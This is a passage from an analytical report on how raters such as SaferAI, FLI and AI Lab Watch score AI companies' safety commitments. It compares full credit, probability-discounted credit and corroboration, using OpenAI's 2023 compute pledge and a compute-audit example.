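SaferAI's version of full credit is narrower and more systematic than FLI's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are plans for managing catastrophic risks, on 65 criteria. For each company on each criterion, it gives the score, the passages behind it, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

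Each score is one of seven values from 0 to 100 percent. A company that does not mention a practice gets 0, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10, and one that addresses it partially, with sparse detail, gets 25. The researchers give a lower score for "we may consider" than for "we will". They then average the scores, weighting each criterion by how important they think it is. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

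So a company does not get full marks just for bringing up a subject. The researchers are strict about what a commitment says, how detailed it is and how firmly the company makes it, but much more trusting about whether the company will act on it. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess the frameworks "at face value". In their limitations section, they explain that a company with strong internal practices may score too low because it has written little down, while another may score too high because it makes detailed commitments and doesn't follow them. Their example of the second is xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They conclude that outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of company apart without independent auditing.

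The researchers also warn that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could define a threshold for dangerous capabilities, score well for having one, and set it so high that it catches nothing before release. The wording of the scale obscures this a little, because a score of 75 percent means, among other things, that "implementation appears thorough", but the researchers had only the framework to go on. A reader who sees the score without the limitations section could easily mistake it for a judgement of what the company does.

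Scores also depend on which documents a rater reads. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, considered everything the companies had published. In the later study, Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, because they see these as formal commitments to continuing practice, while a research paper may describe something a company tried once. They ask, for example, whether a rater should still credit Anthropic for the open-ended attempts to find flaws in its models that it described in 2022 if its current framework leaves them out. Reading only the frameworks makes the comparison fairer to small companies, which publish less, but it also changes the ranking. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 in the study, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on some subjects,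 and these earn points under full credit.

### Why a rater might choose full credit

Giving full credit for a company's statement takes raters little time, which matters because they have so much to score. With nine companies and 37 indicators, FLI has to fill 333 cells in its grading sheets about twice a year. SaferAI's four scorers and reviewers went through more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words to justify their scores. They would have published nothing if they had needed an auditor's report for each of the 780 pairs.

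The rule also treats a statement the same way whichever company makes it. This is valuable because raters are not neutral. FLI campaigns on AI risk, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third in SaferAI's ranking. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and nothing suggests that it influenced the score. But readers would have had more reason to worry if they had also been deciding which companies to believe. Because they scored quoted text, anyone who doubts G42's score of 24 percent can read the quotations and rescore them.

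Taking every company's statements as true can still treat companies unequally, however, because publishing voluntary policies is normal in some places and not in others. For this reason, FLI gives its graders a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they do not judge Chinese companies by assumptions drawn from the United States and Europe. Full credit cannot correct for the difference, because a company that says nothing has made no statement to credit.

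A rater who takes every company's statement as true also avoids guessing at motives. SaferAI's two errors are in opposite directions, so a rater correcting for them would have to decide which companies were hiding good work and which were exaggerating. Outsiders have little basis for deciding this, and a rater who gets it wrong may accuse an honest company of lying.

Finally, raters who reward companies for putting things in writing help create a record. According to FLI, the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework said the company "would put on hold further deployment or development" in certain circumstances. The second version said only that the company's response might involve doing so, and the third contained no such commitment. FLI noticed the change because Google DeepMind had published the earlier wording. When a company weakens a commitment in this way, a rater using full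 credit can lower its score without inside information.

The record can also have legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. What counts as a violation is still unclear. But a commitment in a published framework is now riskier for a company than the same words in a blog post, which is an argument for giving it more credit.

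### Cheap talk

The main problem with full credit is that it may make the statements it relies on uninformative. Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how much a listener can learn from such statements depends on how closely the speaker's and listener's interests align.

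In the standard version of their model, applied to ratings, a company's true safety effort is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows this number. The rater wants to give a score equal to the true effort, while the company wants a score that is higher by a fixed amount, *b*, which the rater knows. Each is worse off the further the score is from the one it wants.

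If *b* is zero, the company can simply state its number, and the rater can believe it. If *b* is 0.1, the rater can't believe exact numbers, because it knows every company would add a bit to its own. Companies can then credibly report only whether their effort is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". The rater gives each group its average, which is 0.15 for the low group and 0.65 for the high one. A company at exactly 0.3 would like a score of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Companies below 0.3 do better by saying "low" and those above it by saying "high", so they all tell the truth.

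Companies can use *n* different messages truthfully only if 2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* is 0.1, this value is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so companies can use two messages truthfully but not three. When *b* is 0.25 or more, they can't use even two, and the rater can learn nothing from what a company says.

Most AI companies presumably want the highest grade they can get, however they actually behave, rather than one slightly above what they deserve. If so, raters can't tell good companies from bad ones by what they say, because every company would say whatever earned a better score.

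The rater in this model knows what the company wants and adjusts for it. A rater who gives full credit makes no adjustment, so a company that cares only about its score can make whichever statement earns the most points. Suppose that half of all companies do serious safety research. If 90 percent of those companies claim to do it, and 30 percent of the others do too, a company that makes the claim has a 75 percent chance of being serious. Awarding points for the claim gives the remaining companies a reason to make it, and if they all do, the chance falls to 50 percent, the same as before any company made a claim.

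Full credit hurts honest companies most. If Larkspur truthfully reports 5 percent, and a rival that spends 1 percent reports 10, the rival is rated higher. Larkspur can then exaggerate too or stop publishing the figure. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own work, which is that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

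The theory does not fit the evidence perfectly. If companies could exaggerate their safety claims without consequence, FLI's staffing question should have produced some impressive numbers, since nobody could have checked them and FLI had promised to assume that official reports were true. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave no numbers, and Z.ai's "10+" is a modest figure. Companies may have avoided giving false numbers because hundreds of employees could recognise them as false, and any of them might tell a reporter. Another explanation is that giving a number would have done little for the companies' scores, since no indicator counts staff. They may also have wanted to keep their true numbers from competitors. The first explanation favours full credit, but the second does not, because it suggests that companies might answer differently if FLI began to award points for headcount.

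Claims also differ in how much a company risks by making them. Existing records contradict a false report about last month's compute, whereas a company can make a promise sincerely and decide later whether to keep it.

### The pledge in July 2023

If a rater in July 2023 had offered ten points for committing a stated share of compute to research on controlling future AI, OpenAI would have earned all ten immediately under full credit, because it had published a pledge on its own website that gave the percentage, period and purpose. A competitor that already devoted more to the same research but had not announced it would have earned nothing.

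The rater would also have had to decide what the pledge meant. If her indicator had instead been whether a company gives a fifth of all its compute to safety, she might easily have awarded the points based on the popular reading of the pledge. That would have been too much credit even if OpenAI had kept its word exactly. A rater who gives full credit accepts the company's statement as true, but she still has to read it carefully and settle on one meaning when the company has left several open.

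The ten points were defensible at the time. No one had yet reported that the team was short of compute, and two senior people had put their names to a pledge far more specific than a general statement about taking safety seriously. To refuse credit, a rater would have needed a reason to distrust OpenAI in particular or a rule against crediting promises in general.

She could have kept full credit and written better indicators. Suppose she gives three points for a measurable promise with a deadline, and seven more for a yearly report on how much of it the company has delivered. OpenAI gets three points in July 2023. In the summer of 2024 it still has three, because Kwon and Altman restated the pledge without saying how much compute had gone to safety. This is still full credit, since she would have believed any figure OpenAI reported. But to get the other seven points dishonestly, OpenAI would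 have had to publish a false figure for the compute it had already given to safety, which is a much bigger step than announcing a plan and not carrying it out.

Neither of the two main raters had to make this decision in 2023. The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024, six months after OpenAI disbanded the team. Stelling and colleagues read only safety frameworks for their later study, so a pledge in a web announcement would earn no credit, even if the company kept it.

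In FLI's current index, the pledge would fit best under the indicator on existential safety strategy, because FLI says there that a good strategy needs resources. FLI's Summer 2026 entry on OpenAI's strategy does not mention the 20 percent, although the pledge's four-year period had another year to run. It does mention the $7.5 million that OpenAI committed in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created to fund independent researchers. That sum is tiny compared with a fifth of OpenAI's compute, but a rater can ask the institute whether the money arrived.

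## Discounted credit: lowering the score for doubt

For most resourcing claims, raters have no recipient they can ask for confirmation. A rater who doubts a claim but doesn't want to ignore it can give it discounted credit, which requires her to estimate the probability that the claim is true.

### Turning doubt into points

Three estimates are enough to calculate it. Let *q* be the share of companies that really allocate the resource, *a* the chance that such a company makes the claim, and *b* the chance that a company which does not allocate it makes the claim anyway. (This *b* has nothing to do with the *b* in Crawford and Sobel's model.) The probability that a claim is true is then

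*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here it divides the share of all companies that make the claim truthfully by the share that make it, truthfully or not.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 companies give at least 5 percent of their compute to safety research (*q* = 0.3), and that 90 percent of those 30 say they do (*a* = 0.9). That makes 27 true claims. The number of false claims depends on how many of the other 70 companies say the same.

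| *b* | True claims | False claims | Probability that a claim is true | Points for claiming (out of 10) | Points for saying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 7 | 0.79 | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 35 | 0.44 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 63 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The last column shows the same reasoning applied to silent companies. Three of the 30 companies that do allocate the compute never mention it, so a rater can work out what share of the silent companies allocate it. When *b* is 0.9, companies that allocate the compute and companies that don't are equally likely to claim they do. The claim then carries no information, and a silent company deserves the same three points as one that made it. A rater who gives the silent company zero is still rewarding companies for making the claim, even though she thinks she has discounted it heavily.

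The formula treats a claim as either true or false, but a company can also exaggerate. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Larkspur's alignment team really used 5 percent of its chip-hours, a 30 percent chance that it used 3 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it used 1 percent. If her indicator gives ten points for reaching 5 percent and nothing for less, Larkspur gets six points. If it gives two points for each percentage point up to five, Larkspur gets eight, because her expected share is 4 percent. Her doubts are the same in both cases, so she should decide what the indicator rewards before she discounts anything.

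### Reasons for a larger or smaller discount

Multiplying *a* and *b* by the same number leaves the result unchanged, so the rater needs to know how many times more often companies with the resource make the claim than companies without it, not how often companies make it overall.

An exact claim usually deserves a smaller discount than a vague one, although the vague one is more likely to be true. Precision helps only if it lets somebody inside the company contradict the claim. Larkspur's second announcement, that it devotes "substantial computing power" to safety, is probably true in some sense. But a company that gives safety 1 percent could say the same thing without lying, so the announcement is hardly evidence of a 5 percent share, and *b* is close to 0.9. That company could make Larkspur's first announcement, with its dates, total and job log, only by stating something its own engineers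 could see was false, so a *b* nearer 0.1 is reasonable for that one.

A company's record on earlier promises also matters. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if they approach certain danger levels. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute recommends that Anthropic "restore credibility of commitments". This is a good reason to discount promises from all four companies, but it barely helps a rater distinguish between them.

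Raters can use Laplace's rule of succession to turn a company's record into a probability. If the company has kept *k* out of *n* comparable promises, the estimated chance that it keeps the next one is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). That chance is 67 percent for a company that kept three out of four, and 50 percent for a company with no record. But raters only know the outcome of promises they could check. A company has more reason to keep those than to keep a promise about its internal use of chips, so its visible record probably overstates how likely it is to keep the second kind.

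A named person who answers for a claim stakes their reputation on it, as Leike did when he signed the announcement of the 20 percent pledge and repeated the promise to Filan three weeks later. A named person can also embarrass the company later, as Leike did when he resigned. But his signature would have been stronger evidence if he had controlled the chips. OpenAI listed Leike and Sutskever as authors, and "Leopold Aschenbrenner and others from the Superalignment team" as contributors, so everyone it named was on the team that hoped to use the compute. Sutskever had influence as chief scientist, but neither Altman nor Murati signed. A rater should ask who would have to give something up for the company to keep the promise, and check whether that person signed it.

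Finally, a false statement may be illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. It also bars large developers from misstating how they implement their published safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

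SB 53 does not require companies to publish what share of their staff or compute goes to safety. Whether its ban on false statements covers such figures depends on the claim. If a company writes in its framework that a team of 40 people tests its models for catastrophic risks, and the team has 10, the company has probably misstated how it manages those risks. A general figure for "safety compute" is a harder case, because much of that compute may go to everyday problems such as offensive language, and the state would have to show that the error was material. If a company sincerely promises future compute and changes its mind a year later, it has not obviously made a false statement. SB 53 therefore justifies a somewhat smaller discount for reports about work on catastrophic risk, and little or no change to the discount for promises of future compute.

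### When a false claim pays

A company that cares only about its score gains from a false claim when the credit is larger than the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty. Suppose the penalty is equivalent to 50 points in fines, lost reputation and departing staff, and the chance of exposure is 10 percent. The expected penalty is then five points, so the company gains by lying if the claim earns the full ten points but loses if the rater discounts it to 4.4.

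Discounting can therefore deter false claims as well as correct for them, but the deterrence is partly self-defeating. If companies without the resource stop claiming it, *b* falls, and a rater who keeps her estimates up to date will raise the credit. At a *b* of 0.1 she awards 7.9 points, which makes lying worthwhile again. With these numbers, the process settles where the credit is exactly five points, at a *b* of about 0.39. Nearly four in ten of the companies without the resource then claim to have it, and honest companies that do have it get half the points they deserve.

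The false claims will stop only if exposure becomes more likely or carries a larger penalty, however the rater sets the discount. A 20 percent chance of exposure would raise the expected penalty to ten points, enough to cancel the gain from lying even if the rater gave full credit.

SB 53's fines do not change this calculation much. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the maximum fine of $1 million per violation has an expected value of $100,000. That would do little to deter a company tempted to hold back compute on the scale of OpenAI's pledge, so most of the penalty has to come from its own employees, its customers and the press.

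### Graders who discount by judgement

None of the raters in this report publishes a probability for each claim. When they lower a score because they doubt a company's word, they use their judgement, and outsiders cannot easily see how much they deducted.

FLI lets its expert graders decide how much to discount claims they doubt. It sets no fixed weights within a domain, so a grader who distrusts a company's claims about internal monitoring, for example, can give them little weight. Each expert gives each company one letter grade in every domain the expert covers. FLI averages the letters into a domain score, then averages the six domain scores into the overall grade. It also tells graders which provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are relevant, but only as context, so the method has no rule giving a claim more credit when lying about it would be illegal.

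FLI considers stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice, which would support discounting every commitment in the index. Its comments on Meta give a clearer example. FLI said that Meta's written whistleblowing policy earned reasonable scores for quality, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Meta got a D+ in governance and accountability, the domain that contains the policy. FLI keeps each grader's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the agreement lowered that grade, or whether other concerns mattered more.

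Doubt about any single claim makes little difference to FLI's final grades. A claim about safety resources would fit best in the existential safety domain, which has four indicators and counts for a sixth of the total. If every grader weighted the four indicators equally, moving a company from an F to an A+ on one of them would raise its overall score by 4.3 ÷ 24, or about 0.18 points. OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27 points, so it would stay ahead even if the graders went from fully believing one of its claims to ignoring it.

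AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard Stein-Perlman ran alone, applied part of its discount through the weights, which he based on each criterion's importance for safety and how much signal it provided. A rater who thinks safety compute deserves 10 percent of the total, but has only companies' own figures, could give it 3 percent instead. The same discount then applies to every company, so the rater doesn't have to decide which of them to believe. But a company with unusually good evidence for its figure is discounted as much as a company with none.

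Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers. FLI gives 15 September 2025 as the date of his last update.

None of AI Lab Watch's seven category descriptions mentions the number of safety staff or their share of compute. The closest category, "Boosting safety research", made up 14 percent of the overall score in July 2025. It covered publishing research on extreme risks and helping outside researchers through mentoring and deep access to models. OpenAI scored 37 percent in it, Google DeepMind 56 and Anthropic 68. This contributed about 5 of the 17 points in OpenAI's overall score. Because outsiders can read papers and ask outside researchers what access they got, Stein-Perlman could score much of this category without deciding whether to trust a company's claims about its budget.

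The 20 percent pledge came up when Stein-Perlman launched an earlier version of the site in 2024. A reader of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* complained in the comments that the scores did not reflect OpenAI's "hard commitment" to safety, which the reader put at about 20 percent of the company's budget. Stein-Perlman replied that the commitment was "not huge", because it was a share of a fixed amount while compute use was growing exponentially, and that it might amount to "quite little" by 2027. He would have welcomed a promise of even 5 percent of all OpenAI's compute.

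He objects to the size of the pledge, and his objection would apply even if OpenAI were certain to keep its word, so a discount for doubt does not address it. A rater who thinks a promise is both small and doubtful has to lower the score twice, first by assigning it fewer points and then by multiplying those points by the probability that the company will keep the promise.

Another commenter had heard OpenAI employees outside the Superalignment team complain that the team had too much compute. This is hard to reconcile with the refusals that Fortune's sources described, but both could be true, since even a small share of the chips can look generous to a colleague waiting for some. The complaint is secondhand gossip, and a rater would have been wrong to shrink her discount because of it.

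Stein-Perlman kept a list of what companies had promised, but AI Lab Watch said in the post announcing it that the list was not connected to the scorecard. He thought companies should announce the good things they do and, where relevant, show that they are doing them. Keeping the list separate let him record promises without first deciding how many points each was worth, and it gave later raters something to check.

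### Arbitrary numbers, favourites and disagreement

The most obvious complaint about discounted credit is that raters make the numbers up. Stein-Perlman faced this complaint when he announced his redesigned site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* and admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". One reader asked why the site had so many of them, then. Another called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100 percent, 50 percent or 37 percent was supposed to mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as much better than nothing, and better than any substitute then available, because a more cautious presentation would have left out a lot of real information.

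That defence is reasonable for a one-man project, but the second reader still doesn't know what 37 percent means. When a discount is based on a probability, a score of 4.4 out of ten means the rater expects about 44 out of 100 such claims to be true. If auditors ever open the logs behind a few dozen claims, anyone could compare the rater's estimates with the results.

A score of 4.4 is still wrong for every individual company, because a true claim deserves 10 points and a false one deserves none. In the middle row of the first table, the 62 companies that make the claim receive about 270 points in total, which is what the 27 honest ones deserve. The total is right, but each honest company gets about 5.6 points too few and each dishonest one gets 4.4 too many.

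A rater may also be quicker to believe companies she likes, especially when she estimates *q*. Suppose two companies make the same claim, with *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.5 for both, so their scores differ only if her estimates of *q* do. If she thinks companies like the first really allocate the resource half of the time, the first gets 6.4 points. If she thinks companies like the second do so a tenth of the time, the second gets 1.7.

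She might have a respectable reason for it. A commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* questioned how much weight to give companies' actions when the incentives at OpenAI and Anthropic are so bad for safety. The commenter noted that Google DeepMind's employees hold stock in Alphabet, whose value depends much less on AI in the short term. This may be a fair argument for a higher *q* at Google DeepMind, but a biased rater could also use it, and readers could not tell the difference.

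A published discount table is the best answer to both complaints. In the invented example below, *q* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.9 for every company, while *b* starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.2 for each of these features: the claim is exact enough for an auditor to test, the company has kept comparable promises, a named person who controls the resource answers for it, and a false statement would carry a legal penalty.

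| Features present | *b* | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| One | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Two | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Three | 0.3 | 5.6 |
| All four | 0.1 | 7.9 |

The steps of 0.2 are arbitrary, but the rater has to choose them before she sees which company benefits, and a critic who prefers different steps can quickly recalculate every score. Stelling and colleagues already score every company's commitments against the same criteria, and a discount table would let raters judge the credibility of those commitments just as consistently.

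Companies would study such a table as well. Adding an executive's name to a press release takes little effort, and if every company does it, the rater can no longer use the name to tell honest companies from dishonest ones. She would have to revise the table from time to time, and each revision would give her another chance to favour a company.

Graders will also disagree about the same claim. If three of them put *b* at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they award 7.9, 4.4 and 3.0 points, and the average of 5.1 doesn't show that one of them thinks the claim is worthless. FLI acknowledges an "inherent tension" between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators that make them more concrete. It suggests that raters could apply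 the criteria through surveys, audits or Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read one another's anonymous reasons and then grade again. This would reveal when a grader had missed a fact, but it could also push graders towards agreement without new evidence.

If graders still disagree after discussion, a rater can publish a range instead of a single score. A range of 3.0 to 7.9 looks less impressive than a score of 5.1, but it more accurately reflects what the graders know. It would also discourage readers from ranking companies whose ranges overlap. However, many companies' ranges would overlap, and a rating that can't put companies in order loses much of its power to embarrass the ones at the bottom.

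### A discount for the 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had already secured to superintelligence alignment by July 2027. A rater who wanted to discount that pledge would first have had to set aside a popular misreading of it, which also appeared that month in *AISN 14*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter.

Some well-informed readers saw little reason to doubt the pledge. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced on the index page *Jan Leike*, called it "strong evidence" that OpenAI cared about alignment, because it was "more resources than would be worth spending on a posture". In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the newsletter writer thezvi called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", although he was deeply sceptical that the team's plan would work. Readers this confident might have set *b* to 0.1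 and awarded 7.9 points.

A fifth of a company's compute is too expensive to spend just for show, but a company can promise it without spending anything. The size of OpenAI's pledge would therefore have been strong evidence of sincerity only if OpenAI had already handed over some of the compute or had made it hard to back out.

The pledge does moderately well on the invented table. It barely earns the point for exactness, because it left the schedule and the counting method open and OpenAI did not commit to reporting its progress. A lenient rater would also count Leike's and Sutskever's names, but a strict one would not, because both were on the team that wanted the compute. The pledge gets no credit for SB 53, which did not exist yet. Suppose the rater found no earlier OpenAI promise close enough to compare, and gave no credit for the company's record. The pledge would then have one or two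 of the four features and get between 3.6 and 4.4 points.

Even this may be generous, because it assumes that three in ten companies would really devote that much compute to the problem. Leike said the pledge far exceeded OpenAI's earlier investment in alignment, so OpenAI's past spending gave no reason to expect a fifth, and neither did any known rival's. If *q* is 0.1, the range falls to 1.3–1.7 points.

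A fair discount in July 2023 was therefore at least half, even if everyone at OpenAI, including Leike and Sutskever, was sincere. For a four-year promise, *b* includes companies that mean what they say but later run short of chips, change their leaders or find a more profitable use for the hardware. A rater who expects this often should discount promises more heavily than reports of past spending, even when the same company makes both.

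She could also have lowered the score later without a leak from the company. Suppose she starts at 4.4 points and thinks a company keeping such a promise has a 60 percent chance of publishing a progress figure within a year, while a company not keeping it has a 20 percent chance. If the year passes without a figure, her probability that the company is keeping its promise falls from 44 to 28 percent, and the score drops to 2.8.

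## Credit only with corroboration

A rater who doesn't trust her own probabilities can give a claim no credit until outside evidence supports it. She then doesn't have to guess how many companies exaggerate, and a company can't gain from a false claim unless it can also fake the evidence.

A rater who gives credit only with corroboration still has to decide which evidence is good enough. A study of AI companies' promises to the White House shows that even researchers who demand proof for every point can end up relying on the companies' own documents.

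### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and research into risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these commitments into 30 indicators, each scored 0 or 1, and looked for evidence up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

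A company earned the point only if its own public documents showed that it had kept its promise. It got zero if the documents gave too little evidence or if Wang and colleagues found none. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They thought this fairer, because companies then control their scores by deciding what to publish. They concede that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing anything about it.

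The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13.3 percent.

Companies had to show that they deserved each point, but their own statements could be enough. OpenAI got a point for restricting access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it had described an internal service for managing access. The researchers did not require outside confirmation that the service worked. They also gave credit despite conflicting conduct. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A rater who wanted corroboration would have asked the two organisations about their work with Meta.

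One indicator that comes close to measuring safety resources requires a company to name a trust and safety team and document that the team has adequate resources or authority. Only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, earned it. They got credit for their teams' role in checks before launch and power to block malicious users, not for a budget or headcount. OpenAI got zero because the researchers found a Safety and Security Committee but no mention of a trust and safety team.

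A rater should also decide how to treat missing answers before adding up scores. The study gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Palantir's score alone would account for the difference. The lower figure fits a zero for the company, and the higher one fits the full marks it gets by default in the detailed tables because the researchers don't believe it develops frontier models.

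### Five kinds of evidence

To corroborate a company's claim about safety staff or compute, a rater can look for five kinds of outside evidence, which run roughly from weakest to strongest.

Named staff are the weakest evidence. If Larkspur, the invented company, names the head of its alignment team, the rater can look up the person's papers and past jobs and be fairly sure that the team exists. But she learns nothing about the team's size or budget, and Larkspur chose which names to give her. Names are most useful later, when she can notice if those people leave.

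Published research is better evidence, since outside researchers can read it and sometimes repeat the experiments. The Future of Life Institute has separate indicators for technical safety research and for supporting safety research outside the company. Papers can also establish a minimum for safety staffing and compute. If 40 different Larkspur employees sign safety papers in one year, at least 40 people did some safety work, though a few may have spent only a week on it. If the papers include the amount of compute used in the experiments, the rater can add that up too. But she can't calculate the share of staff or compute that went to safety without knowing the company's totals, and a company that keeps its best safety work secret will look worse than it is.

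Statutory filings can supply a company's total R&D spending. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a company gives the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. An S-1 includes independently audited financial statements, so a rater can trust an R&D total in them much more than one in a blog post. But accounting rules don't require a separate line for safety, and anything else a company writes about safety in a filing is still its own statement. The legal penalty for misleading investors makes that statement more credible but doesn't corroborate it.

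Confirmation by a recipient is stronger because the recipient has its own records, but it works only for resources that leave the company. For everything else, the strongest source is an auditor who sees internal records, and for an internal compute share, an auditor is the only adequate source.

### A grant and an internal share

OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a claim that the recipient can confirm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) named OpenAI among the project's new partners when it announced the first 60 grants and put the fund's total at £27 million. The UK government published a statement quoting an OpenAI vice president. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* gives OpenAI's part as £5.6 million. That equals $7.5 million at about $1.34 to the pound, so the two figures plausibly describe the same money.

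A rater can therefore credit the grant under the strictest rule, but she should still ask whether the money has arrived, because a fund that welcomes a new partner has confirmed only a commitment. The institute can answer by checking its accounts, without seeing anything inside OpenAI. Nobody has to define safety, because the fund's purpose is already public.

Nobody outside the company can corroborate an internal compute share. The compute goes to the company's own safety team, whose members depend on the company for their employment. Chip suppliers know how many chips they sold, and a data centre's landlord knows how much electricity it used, but neither knows which researchers ran which computing jobs.

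The grant also shows that the rule favors spending outsiders can see. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the whole £27 million "a rounding error" next to the trillions going into AI development. The New Yorker valued the compute in OpenAI's 2023 pledge at potentially more than $1 billion, which would be over 130 times the grant. Under the rule, a company could earn points for the small gift and none for the much larger internal effort, even if both were real. If raters rely on the rule heavily, companies will have a reason to move safety money into work that outsiders can see. That would be good for independent researchers, but it could leave less for work that only the company's own staff can do.

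### Auditing a 20 percent claim

Suppose Larkspur now claims that it used 20 percent of its compute for safety in the first half of the year, and gives an auditor access.

She first works out how many chip-hours Larkspur's machines could have delivered, using purchase orders, cloud contracts and data-centre bills. She asks the suppliers to confirm these records directly, as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance. If the job log adds up to much less than that total, either the chips were idle or the log is incomplete, and she has to find out which.

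Next she takes the usage logs and groups them by project, converting every chip to a common standard. Larkspur's log comes to 10 million standard chip-hours:

| Project | Chip-hours | Share | Safety, narrowly defined? | Safety, broadly defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI smarter than people | 200,000 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Studying the insides of current models | 300,000 | 3% | No | Yes |
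| Training the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests | 800,000 | 8% | No | Yes |
| Testing new models before release | 300,000 | 3% | No | Yes |
| Screening users' messages for abuse | 400,000 | 4% | No | Yes |
| Everything else, including idle time | 8,000,000 | 80% | No | No |

Then she classifies the projects. Larkspur gave safety 2 percent under the narrow definition, which covers only research on future systems, and 20 percent under the broad one. Both figures come from the same logs, and every entry in them is accurate. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement is close to the narrow definition, and Altman's restatement a year later is close to the broad one.

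To choose between the two percentages, the auditor needs the definition Larkspur was using when it made the claim, preferably in a dated document, because further study of the logs can't settle the question. If there isn't one, she should report both percentages and let the rater choose the one that fits the rating indicator. She must not accept a definition that Larkspur wrote after seeing the results.

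Next she tests the labels. The log may contain hundreds of thousands of jobs, too many to read, so she takes a sample. Most jobs are tiny, so a random sample of jobs would miss most of the compute. She should instead draw 100 chip-hours at random from the 2 million that Larkspur labelled as safety, which makes large jobs more likely to come up. For each chip-hour, she reads the job's code, looks at its data and talks to its owner. If 10 of the 100 turn out to be ordinary product work, her best estimate of the safety share falls from 20 to 18 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error from about 16.5 to 19 percent. Even if she finds no errors, she can only rule out an error rate above about 3 percent, so the share could still be as low as 19.4 percent. She should also sample the other 8 million chip-hours, since an honest company will sometimes mislabel safety work as something else.

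Finally, she compares the result with the claim. This is easy for Larkspur, because the claim is a share of one period's total. For OpenAI's pledge, she would have to add up the compute used for all qualifying work since July 2023 and compare it with a fifth of the compute the company had secured by that month.

### How much access an audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, the auditor works mostly from what the company says, while at the highest she can detect a company that is trying to deceive her. The table lists what matters for a compute claim.

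| Level | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Use of several model versions; written statements; organisation chart and list of key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Compute allocation records; samples of training logs; internal decisions; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
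| AAL-3, high | Detailed compute accounting, with cryptographic proof of where the logs came from; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

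An AAL-1 audit would do almost nothing to corroborate Larkspur's claim, because the auditor would get an organisation chart and a signed statement, which is little more than the rater already had. Brundage and colleagues say that at lower assurance levels, auditors will probably have to take claims about compute use on trust.

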